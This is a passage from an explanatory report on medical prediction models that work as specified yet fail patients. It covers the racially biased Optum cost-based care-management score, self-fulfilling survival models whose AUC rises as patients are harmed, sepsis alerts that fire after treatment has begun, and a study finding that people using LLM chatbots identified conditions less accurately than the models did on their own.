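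The study does not establish why less was spent on Black patients. Based on earlier research, it suggests that poorer patients, even those with insurance, find it harder to reach a clinic or get away from work and children, that many Black patients trust the health system less, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently.

The result at the threshold was much like Beth's. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. (The team checked that the programme itself had not noticeably changed these measurements, since a prediction can alter the outcome it predicts.)

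### How many people the score passed over

A programme that selected by illness would have included more Black patients than the software did, although a simple count would have suggested that the software favoured them. They made up 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile, but they were also much sicker overall, averaging 1.9 active illnesses against 1.2 for White patients.

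To estimate how many more, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the threshold. They compared the White patient just above it with the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more illnesses, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those above the threshold rose to 46.5 per cent. No real software could be expected to achieve this, because the swaps relied on the illnesses patients actually had in the year the score was predicting.

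The team also trained three new models in the same way, each to predict something different, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3 per cent:

| The model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
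| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. These patients accounted for a smaller part of total spending than those selected by predicted total cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

The hospital asked doctors about most of the candidates, so they could have made up for the score's bias, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

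The patients who missed out lost access to care. It is less certain whether their health also suffered, because the study did not follow them. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, note that some randomised trials of care management found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, while others found little or no effect. A patient passed over for an ineffective programme would not have lost much.

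### A badly chosen target

It is fair to say that the software was fine and its designers picked the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues agree, and they consider the choice of target perhaps the most important decision in building such a model. But this doesn't tell a tester how to find the mistake. Software that predicted everyone's costs to the dollar would pass every test of cost prediction, including separate tests for each race, and would still rank Beth below Anna, because Beth really does cost less.

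The real software came close to passing such a test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, a difference of 3 per cent. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of 4 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that one could call the algorithm unbiased by this measure.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on how health researchers choose what to measure, also argues that cost would have passed conventional checks as a reliable, well-measured quantity, and that the model would have passed too. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem *performance-invariant bias*, in which a model performs equally well for two groups but the people it selects from one differ from those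 it selects from the other.

To find the problem, an auditor has to compare the score with a measure of need that does not come from costs. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals adopt it, sets three conditions for such a measure. The measure must not depend on the quantity the model learned to predict, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of use, and it must come from outside the model's training data. If no available measure meets all three conditions, *RISED* treats the audit as informative only.

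The number of chronic illnesses is a better measure than cost but does not fully meet these conditions, because patients only get a diagnosis if they see a doctor. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the gap in health was larger than the study found.

### Who intended what

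The software was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, whose parent, UnitedHealth Group, also owns a large health insurer. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company responded that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care that doctors could then address.

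The company's claim about cost is correct, but it is a claim about functional correctness. Obermeyer and colleagues say the algorithm's stated goal is to predict complex health needs so that hospitals can offer help with them. Brian Powers, one of the study's authors, told the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical trade publisher, that the harm comes from using a cost predictor to allocate resources to those with the greatest need. On this view, the error was in how people used the prediction, and both the company that sold the software for this purpose and the hospital that set the thresholds contributed to it.

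The hospital had its own reasons to care about cost. Insurers had begun to use contracts that pass some of the financial risk of patients' care to hospitals and doctors, which gives both a reason to limit spending. A hospital with such a contract wants to do this as well as help its sickest patients. But total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and raises spending on things like primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money would have done better to predict avoidable costs, which would also have brought in more Black patients than predicting total costs.

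The algorithm could disadvantage Black patients without anyone intending it, and New York's regulators did not think intent mattered. In October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they said the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

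Optum repeated the researchers' analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. They tested this on past data, and the paper describes putting the change into the product as a goal.

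### Targets in 2025 and 2026

Sheth and colleagues report that care management programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes, still usually choose patients by predicted cost or predicted use of hospitals and emergency departments. These programmes typically enrol 3 to 5 per cent of members.

Obermeyer's team could not publish the patients' records from the 2019 case, so it released synthetic records generated from them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic records in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses and compared it with the actual number. The averages were almost identical, at 1.35 and 1.36, but only because the score predicted too few illnesses for the sickest third of the records and too many for the rest. For a group containing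 the sickest 3 per cent, it predicted 4.3 illnesses when the actual average was 7.7.

About half of Black patients' records were in the underestimated third, compared with a third of White patients' records. The score therefore disadvantaged Black patients partly because it underestimated very sick people of any race. Even within that third, it underestimated Black patients by 0.61 more illnesses than White patients. When the researchers trained two new models that differed only in their target, the one that predicted illness had a much smaller racial gap than the one that predicted cost.

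Modenesi and colleagues also found a gap between men and women, which checking race alone would not reveal. Their cost model overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73, so using it to select patients would put sick men at a disadvantage. The commercial score's gap was 0.11. All these figures describe artificial records, and the hospital's real patients may have differed.

Ideally, developers would notice a bad target before they build anything. Gulamali and colleagues estimate how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group of patients. If Black and White patients labelled "high risk" need very different amounts, the label probably picks out different kinds of people in each group. In a sample of 1,024 records from the cost case, the amounts differed clearly when the label was total cost but not detectably when it was chronic illness, although a small sample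 could miss a modest difference.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes testing whether a model predicts its intended outcomes better than an outcome it should not be predicting. She tried the test on university admissions and criminal justice rather than health. It could be applied to a care-management score, with illness as the intended outcome and cost as the improper one, but someone would first have to suspect that cost was the wrong outcome, and in 2019 the industry was using cost as its measure of accuracy.

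Sheth and colleagues question the other assumption behind these programmes, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator costs a great deal but can't use a care coordinator, whereas someone who has just started on insulin may benefit a lot from one. In a study of 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, one group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected without the switch (95 per cent confidence interval 72 to 113).

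The clinics were not assigned at random, and most of the authors work for Waymark, which ran the programme and whose funding depends on reducing such visits. Like the old target, the new one may also miss sick people who stay away from hospitals, as Beth tends to. They could be left out before the ranking began, because both groups of clinics considered only the 30 per cent of patients with the highest predicted use of emergency and hospital care. The model also counted a benefit only when such use fell.

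## A survival model whose use harms patients and raises its accuracy score

Doctors use outcome prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of outcomes such as a heart attack or death. Hospitals often set treatment rules based on these predictions. People at high risk of a heart attack get cholesterol-lowering drugs, and during a ventilator shortage doctors may reserve ventilators for the patients most likely to survive. Hospitals generally adopt such a model because it predicted accurately in a validation study.

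van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that goes wrong by relying on this evidence. The hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment is palliative, so it is not meant to cure them, and it has side effects. Experts advise the hospital to treat fewer people. It decides to keep radiotherapy for those with the longest expected survival, on the assumption that for them the side effects are worth bearing. Researchers then use the hospital's old records to build a model that predicts, from how fast a tumour is growing, whether the patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a poor outlook and the hospital stops treating them.

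But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital now gives radiotherapy to patients who gain nothing from it and withholds it from those who would benefit. More of the patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, so the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors more accurately.

This model predicts something that patients and doctors care about, unlike the care-management software, which had a wrongly chosen target. The specification, S, is to rank patients by their chance of surviving six months. The requirement, R, is that patients who would benefit from radiotherapy get it. The domain assumption linking them, that patients with the best outlook have the most to gain from treatment, is false.

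Doctors do ration treatment in this way. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite this as an example of the practice but do not claim that the score has harmed anyone.

### Discrimination and calibration

*Discrimination* is how well a model's predictions separate people who have an outcome from people who do not. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If one survivor and one patient who died are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the survivor the higher chance of survival, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Only the ranking matters, so halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged.

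*Calibration* is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 45 per cent chance of survival, about 45 of them should survive. A model that gives everybody the average chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

### Twenty more deaths and a higher AUC

In an invented example, a hospital has 200 patients with tumours. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 60 per cent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 45 per cent of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 25 per cent without it. The hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy, so the model learns from its records to predict 60 per cent survival for the first group and 45 per cent for the second. The hospital then treats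 only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

| | Treating everyone | Treating only slow tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: survive / die | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Fast tumours: survive / die | 45 / 55 | 25 / 75 |
| Overall survival | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 85 of 200 (42.5%) |
| Share of survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 105 (57.1%) | 60 of 85 (70.6%) |
| Share of deaths with fast tumours | 55 of 95 (57.9%) | 75 of 115 (65.2%) |
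| AUC | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The share of survivors to whom the model gave the better outlook is its sensitivity, and the share of deaths to which it gave the worse outlook is its specificity. As van Amsterdam and colleagues show, with only two kinds of patient the AUC is the average of the two:

AUC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Under the old policy there are 105 × 95 = 9,975 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,300 of these pairs correctly and ties on 4,875. Each tie counts as half, so the result is (3,300 + 2,437.5) / 9,975, or 0.575.

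Twenty more patients die under the new policy, all of them with fast-growing tumours. The model had already predicted worse survival for these patients, so their deaths raise its AUC. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was doing better in practice than it had on the old records.

Checking the model's calibration would reveal the harm. The model predicts that 45 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 25 do. The check works because the prediction reflects how such patients fared when they still got radiotherapy.

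However, a hospital that finds its model badly calibrated may retrain it on recent data. The new version would predict 25 per cent for fast-growing tumours, which is correct as long as nobody treats them, and the hospital would find nothing wrong at the next check. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a viewpoint article that van Amsterdam co-wrote, illustrates this with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. An imaginary hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0 per cent for similar patients. If ECMO had improved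 in the meantime, the hospital could not tell, because it no longer tries ECMO on these patients.

### The general result

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen. In their setting, each patient has a feature x with two possible values, such as slow or fast tumour growth. The model f gives each patient a predicted probability f(x), and the hospital picks a threshold λ. Three definitions follow:

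- A *policy informed by the model* treats a patient if f(x) > λ and otherwise does not.
- The model, with its threshold, is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one.
- The model is *harmful* for a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one.

The definition of "self-fulfilling" here is technical and differs from ordinary speech, where a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people act on it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Both occur in the radiotherapy example. If the treatment never shortens anyone's life, 55 of the 75 untreated patients who died would have died even with it and the other 20 would have lived, but nobody can tell which patients were which.

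The main result assumes that the hospital treated everyone or no one before it had the model, that it now treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The proof also needs each group to include some patients who have the outcome and some who don't. Under these assumptions, the model must be self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers either group's chance of the predicted outcome. It is harmful if the new policy withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions.

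The result holds because the policy changes for only one of the two groups. Suppose the model predicts survival, and treatment improves it. In a hospital that used to treat everyone, the patients with the worse outlook lose their treatment and do worse, which widens the gap between the groups and raises the AUC. In a hospital that used to treat no one, the patients with the better outlook gain treatment and do even better. This also widens the gap and raises the AUC, but this time because more people survive.

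A model with an excellent AUC on historical data can be harmful and self-fulfilling as easily as one with a poor AUC, and a successful test on another hospital's past patients would not rule this out.

### Reading a change in the AUC

To interpret a change in the AUC, one must also know what the hospital did before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possible cases, and under their assumptions these are the only ones in which outcomes change:

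| What the model predicts, and whom the hospital now treats | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; treats those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival; treats those likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; treats those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
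| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; treats those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital is in the top row. The bottom row describes a more familiar use of prediction, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to people at high risk. In this hypothetical example, 100 people have a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack without the drug, and another 100 have a 15 per cent risk. Doctors give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 55 to 35, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.54. The high-risk group's risk is now 20 per cent, close to the other group's 15 per cent, so the model's predictions barely separate people who have heart attacks from those who don't. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, and 20 more people would then have heart attacks.

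Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a victim of its own success. Their example is a model that warns doctors when it predicts that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays high enough, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

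van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend the table for evaluating new models. They offer it as a way to work out afterwards whether harm may have occurred at a hospital that introduced a model without a proper trial. Real hospitals rarely fit the assumptions exactly, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others even without a model.

The researchers also ran simulations to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions. In these, 20 or 50 per cent of patients had the feature. Having the feature multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5, and treatment multiplied them by between 1/2.5 and 2.5. (In the radiotherapy example, treatment raises the odds of survival for fast-growing tumours from 1:3 to 9:11, a factor of about 2.5.) The simulations also varied how much the effect of treatment differed between the two groups.

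Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at many of these settings, including some where treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, as it does in the example. They also appeared when treatment helped one group and hurt the other, where the theorem gives no guarantee either way. So these models can arise without extreme conditions. But the researchers chose the settings and used no patient data, so we can't tell from the simulations how common such models are in hospitals.

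### If calibration never changes

According to a second theorem, if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after the hospital starts using it, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome.

The proof is short. Calibration on the old records means that f(x) equals the group's survival under the old policy. Calibration afterwards means that f(x) also equals its survival under the new one, so the two survival rates are the same. The difference between them can also be written as a product:

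new survival − old survival = (change in treatment) × (effect of treatment)

If the left side is zero, at least one factor on the right must be zero. For the fast-growing tumours, the change in treatment is −1, because the hospital goes from treating all of these patients to treating none. The effect of treatment is 0.20, so survival falls by 0.20 and the model can't stay calibrated.

Under these assumptions, a model whose predictions stay calibrated in use cannot have worsened the outcome it predicts for either group. A hospital can therefore rule out this harm by counting a model as working as intended only if it meets this condition.

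The guarantee is weaker outside the two-group setting. Suppose two kinds of patient both have a predicted survival of 45 per cent, and without treatment survival would fall to 25 per cent for one kind and rise to 65 per cent for the other. If the two kinds are equally common and the hospital stops treating both, average survival stays at 45 per cent, so the model is still calibrated even though one kind of patient is dying more often. Other changes in care can also hide harm. If a new drug happened to raise survival among untreated patients with fast-growing tumours to 45 per cent, the prediction would look right even if radiotherapy could have saved more of them.

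van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is too strong, because their theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60 and 45 per cent and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them.

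Losing calibration doesn't prove harm either. The heart attack model predicts a 40 per cent risk for people whose risk, thanks to the drug, turns out to be 20 per cent. To tell success from failure, the hospital has to check whether patients did better or worse than predicted, and then rule out other explanations.

### Sepsis alerts that come after treatment

Doctors' decisions also distort accuracy scores in real hospitals. Treating sepsis early saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released the first version of one of the most widely used programs in 2018.

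Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and varied how late in the stay a prediction could still count. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 84.8 per cent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

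| Predictions that count | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model was slightly worse than guessing. About 5 per cent of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, roughly the same share as among all patients.

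Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs, including antibiotics, reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a doctor who suspected sepsis prescribed antibiotics, the score could rise and an alert could follow, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it. Here the treatment changed the prediction, the reverse of the radiotherapy case, but the AUC again rose for a reason that did not help patients.

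The formal criteria are also late by doctors' standards. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a common definition of sepsis. A model could predict several hours in advance that a patient will meet that definition and still be too late to help.

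An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published findings that it improved patients' outcomes. Kamran and colleagues did not measure outcomes, so their results do not contradict this. An order for a lactate test also does not prove that a doctor had recognised sepsis.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. For predictions made before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis, the AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90.

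The alerts were live during this study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both the culture and the antibiotics, which could cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

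Hiding the scores from doctors removes this problem altogether. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, so its predictions could not affect care. Its AUC was 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis. Counting only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but it fell to 0.75 when counting only those made before the first lactate test. A measure of the alerts' precision rose in that last case. The second version's accuracy is therefore not just a product of its own alerts, though some of it may still depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

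The AUC also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 for the second version when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A nurse deciding whether to act on the current alert may care more about the lower figure.

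Neither the four-system study nor the silent test measured whether the second version saves lives. A silent test can't measure this, because nobody acts on the predictions.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The closest real parallel to the radiotherapy case involves predictions by doctors rather than software. Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If tests suggest severe brain damage, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) describes such a patient, a 62-year-old called Hans, who dies after his doctors predict a very poor quality of life at best. Even if withdrawing life support was reasonable, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

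*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh, 1,431 died without it becoming clear what continued treatment would have achieved. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have limited their treatment too. Small panels drawn from 38 international experts reviewed every case. Each panel member estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

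At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1 per cent or more in 913 cases (64 per cent), and every expert on the panel did in 227. All the experts put the chance below 10 per cent in 1,228 cases (86 per cent), and all put it at 10 per cent or more in only 18. On these estimates, some of the patients would probably have recovered, but most would have died or stayed unconscious anyway. The estimates are themselves prognoses, made by experts who knew that the patients had died.

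Other evidence is more reassuring. At the centre described in *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation after cardiac arrest* (2021), doctors kept some patients on life support despite poor test results, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients over Time* (2023) cites a large study in which a poor prognosis was never wrong if two different kinds of test agreed on it. Such results are convincing only if enough patients stayed on life support, because when a patient dies after life support is withdrawn, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong. The patients who stayed on life support may also have differed from those who did not.

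Software that learns from these deaths could make the problem worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, so that AI predictions need not be more self-fulfilling than doctors' own. The model would then have less to learn from. The method would also work poorly at a hospital that always withdraws treatment from a certain kind of patient, because the hospital would have no outcomes for similar patients whose treatment continued.

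### Predicting the effect of treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial* to find out whether using a model helps patients. Researchers randomly assign doctors, wards or hospitals to work with or without the model, then compare patients' outcomes. With the survival rates from the radiotherapy example, 42.5 per cent of patients would survive where doctors used the model and 52.5 per cent elsewhere. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 390 in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and one that randomised wards would need more.

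Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is cheaper than a trial but less reliable, because other aspects of care may change at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are costly, can take years and can sometimes be unethical. By the time the results appear, the model may be out of date, and the results may not apply to hospitals with different patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues interpret the FDA's and the European Medicines Agency's principles for monitoring medical AI as focusing on whether a model keeps predicting well. Under that kind of monitoring, the radiotherapy model could pass and the heart attack model could fail.

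Developers can also build a model that estimates each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. The difference is the *conditional average treatment effect*, the average effect among patients with the same features. In the radiotherapy example, it is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones. Ranking patients by this effect reverses the survival model's order. The hospital would treat only the fast-growing tumours, keeping overall survival at 52.5 per cent while halving the number of people who suffer the side effects.

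The data are hard to get because this hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy, so its records cannot show that only 25 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive without it. The developers would need results from a randomised trial of radiotherapy, or records from hospitals that left some of these patients untreated. If they use only records, they must assume that they have accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients that affects survival. For instance, if doctors elsewhere had mainly withheld radiotherapy from the frailest patients, and the records did not include frailty, the treatment would look more effective than it is.

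## Chatbots that know the diagnosis and users who do not get it

Unlike the radiotherapy model, which took its inputs from hospital records, a medical chatbot has to get them from the patient, who decides which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the answer. Over 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI's own figures, cited in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026).

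Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Given a full written description, the models could nearly always name a plausible illness. People who used them usually couldn't, and did worse than people without a chatbot.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

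Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems people might face in everyday life, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best course of action, which could be self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a trip to A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

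The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in the late summer and autumn of 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. For each, they chose one of the five actions and listed the conditions that had led them to it. Each group gave 600 answers.

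The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They had registered the plan for the human experiment in advance, but added these tests later.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
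| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

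Failures on the two tasks had different causes. When naming conditions, the models alone failed in about 5% of cases and their users in more than 65%, so nearly all the failures arose in the exchange between them. When choosing an action, the models alone failed in about 44% of cases and their users in about 56%. Even participants who passed on every detail and followed the model's advice exactly would have chosen wrongly more than 40% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users could be due to chance.

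Suppose the specification, S, is that the chatbot gives the right answer when it has a full description of the case, and the requirement, R, is that people who consult it end up with the right idea of what might be wrong. The models came close to meeting S when identifying conditions but not when recommending actions, so only identifying conditions is a good example of a system that works as intended and still fails its users. Meeting S achieves R only if users supply a full description and recognise the right part of the answer, and both assumptions were often false.

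The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions raised the chance of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well name more.

### Where the information went missing

Averaged over the three models, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario, a drop of 26 percentage points. The figure fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

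The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what participants told the chatbots. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

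One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose, but only to test the chatbot's suggestions, not to cause harm as an attacker might. Patients may also not know which details matter, which is why doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the doctor's interview were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Researchers who paste a complete scenario into a chatbot have already supplied the details a doctor would have to ask for.

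On the way out, participants had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two people seem to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as human, and one of them remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". (Doctors can lean too heavily on software as well.)

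The models also made mistakes during the conversations. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One conversation included part of an American phone number and advice to call the Australian emergency line, though all the participants lived in the UK. Some users coped with such errors. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

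### One headache and two answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. His neck is stiff and light hurts his eyes. He needs emergency care, and the doctors' list of possible conditions includes meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, quotes two participants' conversations with GPT-4o about this case. The first mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted. The second described the same symptoms but added that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o replied that it could be meningitis or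 a brain haemorrhage and that the user should go to the emergency room or call the emergency services.

The first participant's failure to mention an important clue, that the headache had started suddenly, was a failure in the exchange. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis however it begins. GPT-4o made its own error by neither raising meningitis as a possibility nor asking how the headache had started.

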